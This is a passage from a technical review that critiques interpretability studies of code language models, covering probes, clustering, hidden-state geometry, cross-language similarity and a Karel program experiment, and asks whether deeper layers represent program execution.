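
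The squared distance between two calls to the same function is then 200*s*² on average. For calls to different functions, the average is 200*s*² + 4, because their first numbers differ by 2. Both squared distances have a standard deviation of about 28*s*².

| Layer | *s* | Same function, average | Different functions, average | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 2 | 6 | 0.3 |
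| Middle | 1 | 200 | 204 | 28 |
| Late | 3 | 1,800 | 1,804 | 255 |

In the early layer, the nearest neighbours of a `plot` are all other `plot`s, so KNN makes no mistakes. In the middle layer, the extra 4 is small compared with chance variation, and KNN is often wrong. In the late layer, KNN does little better than guessing. A linear SVM trained on a few thousand examples classifies every call correctly at all three depths, because it can put all its weight on the first number. The result looks like the one Zhang and colleagues report, but the late layer has only more noise than the early one, not more information about execution.

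Hidden states tend to get larger with depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that each layer adds its output to a running total, which grows unless the new outputs systematically point against it. Zhang and colleagues also found that distances increase with depth in Qwen3.5-9B, though they measured the markers that open each step of a solution, not function calls. They took the increase as a sign of more diverse reasoning.

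If every number in the example tripled, each point would keep the same neighbours. Growth hurts KNN only if the unrelated variation grows faster than the difference between the classes. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found something close to this in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In later layers, between one and five of the 768 numbers dominated the usual measures of similarity. When they removed a single number from the hidden states in BERT's layer 11, the similarities between tokens were almost unrelated to the original ones. The dominant numbers correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation, and were not the ones that most influenced the model's output.

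Some models related to Qwen3.5-9B have the same trait. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which presents the same study as *Echoes of BERT*, reports values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Qwen3.5-9B is newer and larger and may not behave the same way, but this would be worth checking before interpreting any distances in it.

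An easy way to check this is to standardise the hidden states, which means subtracting each number's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every number has equal influence on distance. In the example, this makes all three layers identical to the middle one, so KNN would score the same at every depth. When Timkey and van Schijndel standardised their hidden states, the apparent decline in quality in the later layers disappeared. If KNN's decline in Qwen3.5-9B remained after standardising, a few oversized numbers could not be the cause, though unrelated variation spread over many numbers still could be.

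### The same pattern without execution

The gap between a linear classifier and KNN also appears with labels that have nothing to do with running code. Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested whether the hidden states of Qwen2.5-0.5B reveal which human language a sentence is in. On FLORES-200, a collection of translated sentences, the F1 scores in per cent were:

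| Classifier | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| KNN | 84 | 55 | 72 |

Lopo and colleagues offer an explanation similar to the one in *GeoMathCode*. They argue that in the middle layers, sentences with the same meaning move together whatever their language, so a sentence's neighbours no longer share its language, which can lower KNN accuracy. But they also measured this regrouping directly. The average cosine similarity between translations (how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1) was 0.59 in the first layer, 0.92 in the middle and 0.38 in the last. Even this result should be interpreted carefully in a family of models with such large outliers, since one huge number can make any two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The 0.92 is much stronger evidence of regrouping if unrelated sentences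 score far lower.

*GeoMathCode* has no equivalent measurement for code. Zhang and colleagues say that plotting functions begin to overlap, but they don't report how often KNN confuses two plotting functions compared with, say, a plotting function and one that creates an array. If the confusions became more concentrated between functions with the same role as depth increased, that would strengthen the case for regrouping, but if they spread evenly over all functions, noise would be the better explanation.

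### Labels that could show a shift towards execution

Zhang and colleagues ran the programs only to filter out those that failed, and none of the experiment's labels came from running them. A parser can determine that `ax.plot(x, y)` is a function call, and which function it names, without any record of what the call does.

A more direct test would label functions by computational role. `plot` and `scatter` would share the label "draws", and `array` and `linspace` would share the label "creates numbers". The experimenter would train a classifier on some functions and test it on others, so it could not succeed by memorising names. If accuracy rose with depth, that would be evidence for the claimed shift.

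The role labels would also make a control task possible. When each function has its own label, Hewitt and Liang's random labels don't work as a control, because memorising an arbitrary label for `plot` is as hard as memorising its name. Selectivity should then be close to zero even when accuracy is high, as Li and Subramani found when their probes identified words in natural language. When several functions share a role, accuracy on roles can be compared with accuracy on random groupings of the same functions.

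Even when functions with the same role label have similar hidden states, the similarity may not reflect what the functions do. `plot` and `scatter` both tend to follow `ax.` and precede an opening bracket, so next-token prediction could lead a model to represent them similarly whether or not it represents drawing. Labels obtained by running the code would separate these explanations. For example, `ax.plot([], [])` uses the same function name as any other `plot` call but draws no visible line. An experimenter could train a classifier on the hidden state at the call's closing bracket, where a left-to-right model has already processed the arguments, to predict whether the call added anything visible to the picture.

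### Why pictures of clusters are weak evidence

Zhang and colleagues support their argument with plots made by t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional points in two dimensions. It turns the distances from each point into probabilities that the other points are its neighbours, then arranges the points in the plot so that their neighbour probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible. In these plots, calls to different functions form separate groups, while control flow partly overlaps with data flow and function calls.

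The white space between groups in a t-SNE plot is weak evidence of how well separated they were in the original data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that any plot with clear clusters could also have come from data whose clusters are barely separated, because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. Suppose the squared distances are 2 within a class and 6 between classes, so that points in the other class are 73% farther away. Adding 1,800 makes the squared distances 1,802 and 1,806, so that points in the other class are only 0.1% farther away.

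(Adding a perfectly constant amount would leave KNN unchanged too, because the order of the neighbours stays the same. In the earlier example KNN fails because the added amount varies from pair to pair.)

Overlap in a picture is no more reliable than separation. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%, which produced strikingly different pictures. In another experiment, adding a single point in the middle of the data made two clear clusters disappear from the picture.

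Zhang and colleagues also conclude from the overlap that the hidden states encode "compositional execution semantics", since a `for` loop updates a variable and often calls a function. But one would expect this overlap from grammar alone, because in the parser's tree the loop `for i in range(2)` already contains both a variable and a function call.

### Clusters found without labels

In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) developed Code Concept Analysis (CoCoA), which groups hidden states without labels and then looks for labels that fit the groups. They applied it to CodeBERT, to a related encoder called UniXcoder, and to DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which generates code from left to right.

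The grouping step uses K-means clustering, which starts with a fixed number of centres, assigns each hidden state to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Sharma and colleagues chose 350 groups by trial because a standard method for picking the number was inconclusive. They left out tokens that occurred more than 15,000 times, such as `int`, `{` and `;`, which would have formed large, uninformative clusters. K-means uses straight-line distance, so unusually large values can distort its results, as they do with KNN.

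Next they compared each cluster *C* with categories such as "comparison operator", which came from a parser. A cluster aligns with a category *L* if

|*C* ∩ *L*| / |*C*| ≥ θ

where |*C*| is the number of tokens in the cluster, |*C* ∩ *L*| is the number that also belong to the category, and θ is usually 90%. If 184 of a cluster's 200 tokens are comparison operators, the share is 92%, so the cluster aligns at a threshold of 90% but not at 95%. Coverage works in the other direction, as the percentage of categories that at least one cluster captures. For lexical patterns, such as a shared prefix or suffix, the threshold was 80%.

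Lexical patterns were strongest in the early layers, as the hypothesis predicts, but they persisted. In CodeBERT's last layer, 33% of the clusters still shared a prefix and 31% a suffix. Sharma and colleagues add that in deeper layers these patterns increasingly occur in clusters that also make structural sense, such as groups of variable names with the same ending. Alignment with parser labels was highest in the early and middle layers, then levelled off or declined slightly, although the decline was steeper in UniXcoder.

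This agrees with what syntax probes such as AST-Probe find in the middle layers, but it leaves open what the later layers represent instead. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the later layers favour semantic or task-specific abstractions. A cluster can also lose its alignment because it mixes unrelated tokens. They found some groups that combined control flow, error handling and names, and they interpret these as higher-order abstractions, though a poorly formed cluster would look much the same.

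In the last layer, 328 of CodeBERT's 350 clusters matched a parser label at the 90% threshold, compared with 274 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and 96 for UniXcoder. CodeBERT's 328 clusters covered just half of the categories, 36 in all, so many clusters shared a label. The formula makes common categories easy to match. If 90% of the remaining tokens were identifiers, a random group of tokens would often count as aligned. Clusters can also match through spelling alone, since one that contains only `==` consists entirely of comparison operators. Measuring how much syntax the layers add would require repeating the analysis with shuffled labels and with the token vectors that enter the first layer.

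The share of clusters that align with a set of labels also depends on how fine the labels are. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), which introduced the approach, found that 30% of 1,000 clusters aligned with parts of speech. Merging the parts of speech into nine broad classes raised the share to 50% for the same clusters. The number of clusters may matter less. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) also used 1,000 and found that the results held for other numbers of clusters.

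Fine-tuning also changes the clusters. After Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT to name the syntax-tree node of each token, 341 clusters in its last layer aligned and coverage rose from 50% to 76%. When they fine-tuned it to detect compilation errors instead, 306 clusters aligned and coverage fell to 35%. The last layers are thus organised partly around the model's task, so a decline in syntax there does not necessarily mean that the model is moving towards representing execution.

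### How stable the clusters are

If clusters reflect what code does, they should survive rewriting that leaves its behaviour unchanged. Sharma and colleagues tested this by clustering the hidden states before and after various edits. They paired each old cluster with a new one so that the total overlap was as large as possible, and measured the overlap of each pair by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two clusters together. Their Cluster Sensitivity Index is

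index = 1 − average Jaccard similarity

Suppose a cluster contains `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`, and its partner after the rewrite contains `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `sum`. They share three of their five distinct tokens, a similarity of 0.6, so this pair alone would give an index of 0.4. Lower values indicate greater stability, with 0 meaning no cluster changed and 1 meaning nothing overlaps.

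Sharma and colleagues report an average of 0.288 and conclude that the clusters are semantically grounded. That average covers 14 results, three of which are for fine-tuned models rather than rewrites. The 11 rewrites alone average 0.312, which corresponds to clusters of equal size keeping about 82% of their tokens.

| Edit | Index |
|---|---|
| Replace identifiers with standard names | 0.000 |
| Negate true-or-false expressions | 0.232 |
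| Turn `switch` statements into `if` statements | 0.301 |
| Rename identifiers | 0.325 |
| Insert statements that do nothing | 0.416 |
| Insert extra code for monitoring | 0.440 |
| Reorder statements | 0.469 |

The index of exactly 0 is odd, because other ways of changing names gave about 0.33. That edit may have left the code in the sample unchanged. The high values are more informative. Adding statements that do nothing disturbed the clusters more than renaming did, even though such statements don't change a program's result. Reordering statements had the largest effect, but it preserves behaviour only if the statements don't depend on one another.

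The 0.312 result is hard to judge without knowing how much the clusters vary between runs on the same code. K-means usually starts from random centres, so two runs on identical code can differ. If those runs alone gave an index of 0.3, the rewrites made almost no difference, whereas an index of 0.02 would mean the rewrites moved a large share of the tokens. Stable clusters also wouldn't prove that the clusters reflect what the code means. Turning a `switch` into an `if` leaves names like `abs` and `max` unchanged, so a cluster based purely on spelling could survive the edit.

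### Semantic labels written by a language model

Sharma and colleagues had a language model write labels such as "mathematical operations", which no parser supplies. (They name GPT-4o as the labeller in most places and Gemini 2.0 Flash in another.) For each cluster, the model received the tokens and lines of code containing them, and returned a label, several tags and a short description. They then reduced 1,724 different labels to 43 standard ones. For CodeBERT, 21 clusters ended up with the label "unclear behavioral role".

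One annotator judged 95.8% of the labels acceptable and preferred the semantic ones to labels written by people in 83.2% of cases. These ratings show that the labels fit the tokens, but not why CodeBERT grouped them. Given only the list `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`, a language model would label them as mathematical functions. It would produce the same label whether CodeBERT grouped them for that reason or because all four are short names that precede a bracket and a number.

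*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a variable inside a model can affect the output exactly as predicted even when its human-readable description is incomplete. For example, a variable labelled "sports" can also carry information about gender. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) also uses a language model to name clusters, but it treats the names as hypotheses and does not use them in the measures that discover concepts. CoCoA's clusters do not depend on their names either, but the claim that some of the clusters are semantic depends on those names.

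*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much descriptions of a model's internal features reveal about what the model has learned. It used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model described each feature, and the description was scored by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In larger models, features from networks with random weights often scored about as well as features from trained ones. A random network has learned nothing about meaning, but its features can still respond consistently to particular tokens, which makes them easy to describe.

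Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth only in the trained models, so their later features were less tied to single tokens. This is better evidence of a move away from lexical information than any set of labels, although it comes from ordinary text and doesn't show what the later features represent instead. Sharma and colleagues could apply the same measure to CoCoA by counting the distinct tokens in each cluster, layer by layer, in CodeBERT and in a copy with random weights.

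## What stays the same when a program is rewritten

Hidden states can cluster because tokens share a spelling or because the code does similar things, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the clusters alone. Researchers can separate the two by rewriting a program so that its text changes but its behaviour doesn't, then checking which layers' hidden states change. CoCoA's clusters were only partly preserved after such edits. Other experiments compare the hidden states directly, layer by layer.

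Renaming `x` to `total` in the three-line loop from the first section changes only the tokens. Translating the loop into Java also changes the grammar, adding declared types, braces and a three-part loop header, but `x` still takes the same values. If a layer represented only what the program does, its hidden states would be the same for all three versions. According to the hypothesis, the hidden states should at least grow more alike with depth.

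A layer that produced the same numbers for every program would also pass this test, so the design needs a second comparison, with programs that behave differently. These can be unrelated programs, or the same program with a small edit that changes its behavior, such as replacing addition with multiplication.

### Renamed and translated functions

Yin, Gu and Shen, in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, tried both kinds of rewriting on two left-to-right models, Llama-3.1-8B (a general model with 32 layers) and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (a code model with 64). The functions came from HumanEval-X, a collection of programming problems with tests and solutions in several languages. For the renaming experiment, they replaced every programmer-chosen name with a random string of two to seven letters and digits. They left keywords and library names alone, reran the tests, and kept only the functions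 that still passed. For the translation experiment, they paired solutions to the same problem in two languages, such as Python and Java.

Two versions of a function rarely have the same number of tokens, so their hidden states don't line up one to one. Yin and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all *n* tokens at each layer and compared the averages by cosine similarity:

*v* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *hₙ*) / *n*

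similarity = (*v* · *v′*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*v′*‖)

where *v* and *v′* are the averages for the two versions. Averaging makes any two functions comparable, but it also dilutes whatever only a few tokens carry. If the final value of `x` is present only in the last hidden state of a 100-token function, it makes up a hundredth of the average. High similarity is therefore better evidence of a shared subject or algorithm than of shared program states.

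For both renaming and translation, similarity was highest around layers 8 to 15 in Llama and layers 31 to 43 in Qwen. Yin and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to predict which type of syntax-tree node each token belongs to. The probe's accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum at layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and rose again towards the output. They call the layers with high similarity and low probe accuracy "concept layers", and interpret them as representing a program's logic independently of its programming language.

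Both curves turn around before the last layer, which suggests that abstraction rises and then partly reverses, perhaps because writing the next token again requires the program's names and grammar. If abstraction rose steadily, similarity would be highest in the last layer and syntax would be hardest to read there. The dip in lexical information is compatible with the hypothesis, but it fits less well with the interpretation in *GeoMathCode*, which places the shift towards execution in the deeper layers, where specifics of the text should be coming back.

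"Middle layers" is also a loose description. Layers 8 to 15 are the second quarter of Llama, while layers 31 to 43 run from about halfway to two-thirds of the way through Qwen. Neither measurement uses labels obtained by running the code. The tests only confirmed that the renamed functions still worked, so the "concept" in these layers could be anything that two versions of a function share.

### Similar compared with what?

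Yin and colleagues do not describe a baseline of unrelated functions for their similarity curves. Hidden states often share a large component whatever the input, which can make even unrelated functions look similar. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their second numbers are opposites. Mean-centring subtracts their average, (10, 0), and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1.

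Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, measured the size of this effect in code models. They took solutions to competitive programming problems in 11 languages, averaged the hidden states as Yin and colleagues had done, and compared 10,000 random pairs of programs. Average similarity ranged across layers from 0.74 to 0.97 in CodeLlama-7B and from 0.84 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In StarEncoder, a small encoder, it never fell below 0.94. A score of 0.9 between a function and its translation could therefore be well above the average for random pairs at one layer and below it at another.

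The baseline also changes with depth, so it can alter the shape of a curve as well as its height. In CodeLlama, unrelated programs were least alike around the middle layers. If the same is true of Llama-3.1-8B, the common component would have tended to flatten a peak in the middle, and the peak that Yin and colleagues found would be more impressive than it looks. We can't tell without measuring the baseline in that model.

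Program length is another problem. Solutions averaged about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust, and the average hidden states of two languages were less similar when their typical lengths differed more. Diera and colleagues therefore kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters, mean-centred the hidden states, and calculated at each layer

contrast = average similarity (same problem) − average similarity (different problems)

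using only pairs in different languages. The contrast was positive, and strongest at intermediate to late depth. The increase in similarity between translations therefore survives a proper baseline, though in different models from those of Yin and colleagues, and perhaps somewhat deeper.

Diera and colleagues also found that a linear probe could identify the programming language almost perfectly at nearly every layer. If the models they tested have concept layers, those layers contain something that translations share, but also plenty of information about how the code was written, including its language.

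Another experiment by Yin and colleagues does compare matching programs with non-matching ones. They used the averaged hidden states to detect clones, meaning pieces of code that do the same thing in different ways. A pair counted as a clone if its similarity exceeded a threshold that they had set on separate data, so similarity that is high for all pairs doesn't help. The F1 score peaked at 0.823 at layer 9 in Llama and at about 0.86 at layer 38 in Qwen, inside the concept layers in both cases. Asking the same models in words whether two pieces of code were equivalent gave 0.684 and 0.768. (If half the pairs are clones, calling every pair a clone already scores 0.67.)

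This is better support for concept layers than the similarity curves. But two programs with the same purpose usually also share a subject matter, and a faulty sorting function differs from a correct one in almost nothing but its results. Troshin and Chirkova's probes on smaller models were little better than counting tokens at separating correct solutions from incorrect ones. Comparing correct programs with near-clones that fail a test would show whether the concept layers do better.

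Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, obtained a different curve from the same Llama model. They had 581 programs, each in seven languages, and counted a program as aligned with its translation only if the two were more similar than either was to any non-matching program in the other language. In symbols, program *i* counts if

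*cᵢᵢ* > *cᵢⱼ* and *cᵢᵢ* > *cⱼᵢ* for every other program *j*

where *cᵢⱼ* is the similarity between program *i* in the first language and program *j* in the second. The share of aligned programs rose almost continuously, apart from a dip near the start, and reached about 0.9 on average just before the final layer. Only then did it fall.

Both curves can be correct, because a translation can become easier to pick out even as its raw similarity to the original program falls. Suppose that similarity drops from 0.95 at one layer to 0.80 at a later one, while the score of the most similar other candidate drops from 0.96 to 0.60. Judged by how easily the translation can be picked out, the model returns to language-specific form only at the very end, not from layer 16 onwards.

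However, Kargaran and colleagues' programs come from a website whose solutions use the same variable names in every language. A model that carries names towards the output could match these programs in its late layers without representing what they do. Yin and colleagues tested renaming and translation separately, so shared names may have helped their translated pairs too. Translating and renaming the same program, then ranking it against unrelated ones, would show whether models can match programs without shared names.

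Kargaran and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond mainly to one language. Most were in the first five layers, but those exclusive to a single programming language were mostly in the last three. This fits the idea that representations become language-specific again near the output, although Yin and colleagues found that switching off neurons chosen by the same method didn't reliably harm performance in the intended language. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, 2026) also places the representations that languages share in the middle layers, based on interventions.

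### A peak and a minimum in the same place

AST-Probe recovered syntax trees best from the middle layers, which is roughly where Yin and colleagues found syntax hardest to read. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | encoders with 6 or 12 layers | left-to-right models with 32 and 64 layers |
| The probe predicts | the whole tree, with node labels | one node type per token |
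| Baselines | token vectors alone; layers with random weights | none described |
| Syntax in the middle layers | easiest to read | hardest to read |

What the probe predicts probably matters most. In `x = x + i`, the `+` almost always belongs to an addition, so a probe can label it from its spelling. This may be why BERT did so well on a similar task without any training on code. Accuracy on such a task starts high because the early layers identify the token clearly, and it can fall simply because later layers represent the spelling less clearly.

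To recover a whole tree, the probe has to predict which neighbouring tokens are nested more deeply together, and spelling alone doesn't determine that. CodeBERT's token vectors alone gave only about half the F1 score of its best layer. The score therefore starts low and rises as the layers combine information from several tokens.

Both curves could appear in the same model, with tokens becoming harder to identify while their nesting becomes easier to recover. The minimum at layer 9 would then partly reflect low lexical information in that layer. A control task would help test this. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe could memorise words most easily in the early layers, so correcting for memorisation should lower the scores most there and might make the left side of the U much flatter.

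The right side of the U probably depends more on the kind of model. In the last layers of a left-to-right model, the hidden state of `+` is used to predict the next token, so it encodes that an operand should follow. A probe can infer from this that the current token is an operator. CodeBERT is trained to restore masked tokens, so most of its final hidden states aren't used to predict what comes next.

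Left-to-right models and encoders also differ in the geometry of their hidden states. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the variation in hidden states lies along a single direction, using Wikipedia text. This share was largest in the middle layers of left-to-right models and more even across the layers of encoders. The hidden states had already been mean-centred, so centring doesn't remove this effect. One dominant direction can mask small differences in cosine similarity, and may also make fine distinctions harder for a probe to learn in the middle layers.

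Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the type of model can't be the whole explanation, because even within CodeLlama, a left-to-right model, different syntactic properties were easiest to read at different depths. Research on natural language is similarly mixed. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of work on syntax in language models, describes a gradual and overlapping change across depth instead of separate stages. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) only partly confirmed that syntax comes before semantics.

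Running AST-Probe on Llama-3.1-8B, with the random-layer baseline, would settle much of the conflict. If the score for whole trees rose through layers 8 to 15, the concept layers would contain a good deal of grammatical information that single-token labels miss. If it fell there, the case for a representation of the program that no longer encodes grammar would be much stronger.

### Types that carry over between languages

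An average over a whole function can't show which property has stayed the same. *Beyond Syntax* (North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, 2025) studies one property, the type of a variable, in Python, Java and Go, using LLaMA 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B.

They began with attention heads, the units within a layer that each set their own attention weights. In every model, they found heads in which, across all three languages, a variable's name always gave its largest weight to the token for its declared type. The type comes before the name in Java (`int x`) and after it in Python (`x: int`), so these heads don't just attend to a token at a fixed distance before or after the name.

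North and colleagues next trained nonlinear (MLP) probes to predict a variable's type from the hidden state at its name. Probes trained on one language and tested on another were 95% to 100% accurate in LLaMA 2 and GPT-J. Pythia was less consistent, with 72% accuracy from Go to Java. After they switched off the heads they had found, accuracy from Java to Python in LLaMA 2 fell from 100% to 45%, but Java probes tested on Java still reached 85% to 98% across the three models. The models therefore seem to have a type signal shared across languages as well as language-specific ones. They don't describe switching off other heads for comparison, so part of the drop might come from damaging the model in general.

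The shared signal may also be quite superficial. The type is written in the code, and a word like `int` is the same in all three languages. A head that copied this word to the variable's name would allow nearly perfect transfer even if the model represented nothing about integers. (The abstract also mentions function scope, the part of a program in which a name is valid, but the experiments cover only types.)

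Gorgone and Carcassi made copying harder in *TypeProbe*. They generated 90,000 programs in each of three versions: Java, Python with type annotations, and Python without them. They drew names and values independently for each version, so equivalent programs didn't share them. A program of this kind without annotations could look like this, with a gap in the last line:

```
def f_a(t):
    return t.upper()

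def f_b(k):
    return k * 0.5

n = 12
y = f_?(n)
```

Only `f_b` accepts an integer, so the argument `n` is an integer and the result `y` is a decimal number. In Java, the first line of each function would declare both types. Here, only the value 12 shows the argument's type. Finding the result's type also requires choosing the right function and working out what its body returns.

SantaCoder and CodeLlama can both fill such gaps. They receive the text before the gap, then the text after it, then a marker that asks for the missing piece. Gorgone and Carcassi trained linear probes on the hidden state at the gap marker to predict the argument's type, the result's type or the correct function. There were eight types: strings, truth values, integers, decimal numbers, and lists of each. Selectivity was as follows, at the best layer for each probe:

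| Trained on → tested on | Argument, CodeLlama | Argument, SantaCoder | Result, CodeLlama | Result, SantaCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java → Java | 87 | 87 | 91 | 83 |
| Untyped Python → untyped Python | 84 | 85 | 44 | 40 |
| Java → untyped Python | 73 | 64 | 4 | 15 |
| Untyped Python → Java | 47 | 73 | 45 | 53 |
| Typed Python → Java | 61 | 48 | 84 | 77 |

(With the control at chance level, the maximum is 87.5, so the 91 means that this control scored below chance.)

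A CodeLlama probe for the argument's type transferred well from Java to Python. Trained only on Java, it scored 73 on Python without annotations, so the two languages share a direction for types that doesn't depend on declarations or particular names. The same transfer scored only 4 for the result's type, probably because the Java probe had learned to rely on declared result types, which Python without annotations doesn't have.

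In the other direction, the probe trained on untyped Python reached 45 on Java, slightly more than on its own language. Some shared signal for result types therefore exists, but it is weak when the model has to infer the type. The results for choosing the function are similar. Selectivity there has a maximum of 50, and the two models scored 50 and 47 on Java but only 12 and 4 on untyped Python. The hidden state can hardly encode what a function returns if it barely encodes which function fits.

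The result's type depends on the argument's, so these findings also allow a small test of the order in which the model represents the two. In both versions of Python, the result's type was easiest to read one or two layers after the argument's, as the hypothesis would suggest. In Java, where the program declares both types, the result's type was easiest to read one or two layers before the argument's. These differences are too small to be strong evidence, but they suggest that depth depends on how much the model has to work out, and not just on whether a property is syntax or meaning.

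Gorgone and Carcassi then gave variables and functions names that contradicted their types, such as `var_str` for an integer. With probes trained and tested on untyped Python, selectivity for the argument's type fell from 84 to 61 in CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 in SantaCoder. Transfer between languages sometimes suffered more. For probes trained on Java and tested on typed Python, CodeLlama's score fell from 77 to 36, even though the type annotations were still correct.

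The names always contradicted the types, so a probe that relied only on names would have got every answer wrong. The models therefore retain a good deal of information about the real types, but misleading names interfere with it. Part of the drop may have occurred because names like `var_str` also look different from the random names the probes were trained on. Testing equally unfamiliar names that don't suggest a type would show how much of the drop this explains. Scores fell most in the late layers, where they had been fairly stable on Java and typed Python with random names. This is consistent with names regaining influence as the model prepares its output.

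### Changing what a variable does

All these rewrites keep behaviour fixed. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) also changed what a variable does while keeping its name. They used 11 variable roles from the psychology of programming. In the loop from the first section, `i` is a "stepper", which moves through predictable values, and `x` is a "gatherer", which accumulates them. Replacing `x = x + i` with `x = i` would turn `x` into a "follower", which takes its values from another variable.

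Researchers trained linear probes on five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the model from *GeoMathCode*. Each test pair contained one variable with a given role and a similar one without it. The probes scored the variable with the role higher in about 91% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In a smaller set of pairs, giving the variables neutral names lowered the probes' accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, so they had mostly not relied on how the names were spelled. The same change lowered the accuracy of a classifier that saw only the variable's name from 60% to 49%. However, comments and other names stayed in place and could still have revealed the role.

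The results were more mixed for edits that removed a role. The probes scored the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for a classifier that used only the text of the code up to the same point. But in yes-or-no classification, the probes still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables, because the edits usually lowered the score without lowering it enough to change the classification. The scores evidently also depended on surrounding code that often accompanies a role, such as a loop with a running total, which the edits had left in place.

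Vasson and colleagues tested only four layers per model and mostly report averages over them, so their results don't show how probe performance changes with depth. They do show how much it depends on which token's hidden state the probe reads. At one fixed layer, the probes ranked the original above the edited version 50% to 59% of the time at the variable's own name, and 79% to 92% of the time at the end of the statement. The role becomes readable a few tokens later at the same layer, once the model has processed the rest of the statement.

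## A small model trained from scratch on programs

A language model's internet training data probably includes tutorials and debugging logs that show the values a program passes through as it runs. If a probe finds such values in the model's hidden states, it is hard to tell whether the model computed them or reproduced something similar from its training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model only on programs they have generated themselves. Jin and Rinard (2024) ran the founding experiment of this kind in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. Their training data included the state before and after each program ran, but not the states in between. They tested whether probes could read those intermediate states from the model.

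### Robot programs and their states

The programs are in Karel, a teaching language from the 1970s for steering a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard used 8 by 8 grids containing obstacles and markers, and five commands. `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle is in the way. `turnLeft` and `turnRight` turn it on the spot, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its square. Karel also has loops and conditions, but Jin and Rinard left them out, so each command runs once, in order.

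Small-step semantics defines a language by how each command changes the state. Abstract interpretation simplifies the states while keeping them correct as far as they go. For example, someone who tracks only the signs of numbers still knows that a negative times a positive is negative. Jin and Rinard kept three features: the robot's direction, its position relative to where it started, and whether an obstacle is directly ahead. Suppose the robot starts out facing north, and there is an obstacle one square north and two squares east of it:

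| Command | Direction | Position | Obstacle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | north | start | no |
| `move` | north | 1 north | no |
| `turnRight` | east | 1 north | no |
| `move` | east | 1 north, 1 east | yes |

Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and ran each on five random grids to make the training text. Each example lists the five starting grids with their final grids, one token per square, and then the program. They trained a left-to-right model with 350 million parameters, starting from random weights, to predict the next token of this text. After training, they gave the model 10,000 new sets of grids and had it write a program for each. Of these programs, 92.4% turned all five starting grids into the right final grids.

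### Syntax before semantics

Jin and Rinard divide the training into three phases. In the first half, the model's programs were repetitive and only about 10% were correct. At one point it answered every task with nine `pickMarker` commands. The robot hides the markers on its own square, so this counts as correct whenever the grid should look the same at the end as at the start. In the third quarter, which Jin and Rinard call syntax acquisition, the programs became much more varied and the model got better at predicting the programs in the data, but the share of correct answers rose only to 25%. In the last quarter, which they call semantics acquisition, variety stayed about the same while the share of correct answers rose to over 90%.

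This matches the order in the hypothesis, but these programs have very little syntax. They contain no loops or conditions, so any sequence of the five commands is valid and there is no nesting to learn. Jin and Rinard also restricted the model's output to commands, so it could not have written an invalid program even in the first phase.

The second phase may also have involved some semantics. If each command in the data was drawn independently, earlier commands don't help predict the next one. The model could then improve its predictions only by learning where programs end or by using the grids, and using the grids requires some information about what the commands do. So the experiment may show the model's knowledge of semantics improving gradually, instead of one kind of knowledge following another.

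Larger models also seem to learn syntax before semantics, as in Jin and Rinard's phases. *ObscuraCoder* (2025) cites earlier work in which code models learned syntax much sooner in training than semantics. In English, *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reports that models learned the form of constructions like "not to mention" before their meaning. Code and English both have a real grammar, so these findings are better evidence about syntax than the Karel phases are. But they are about the order of learning during training and don't show whether syntax also comes before semantics across a model's layers.

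### What the probes recovered

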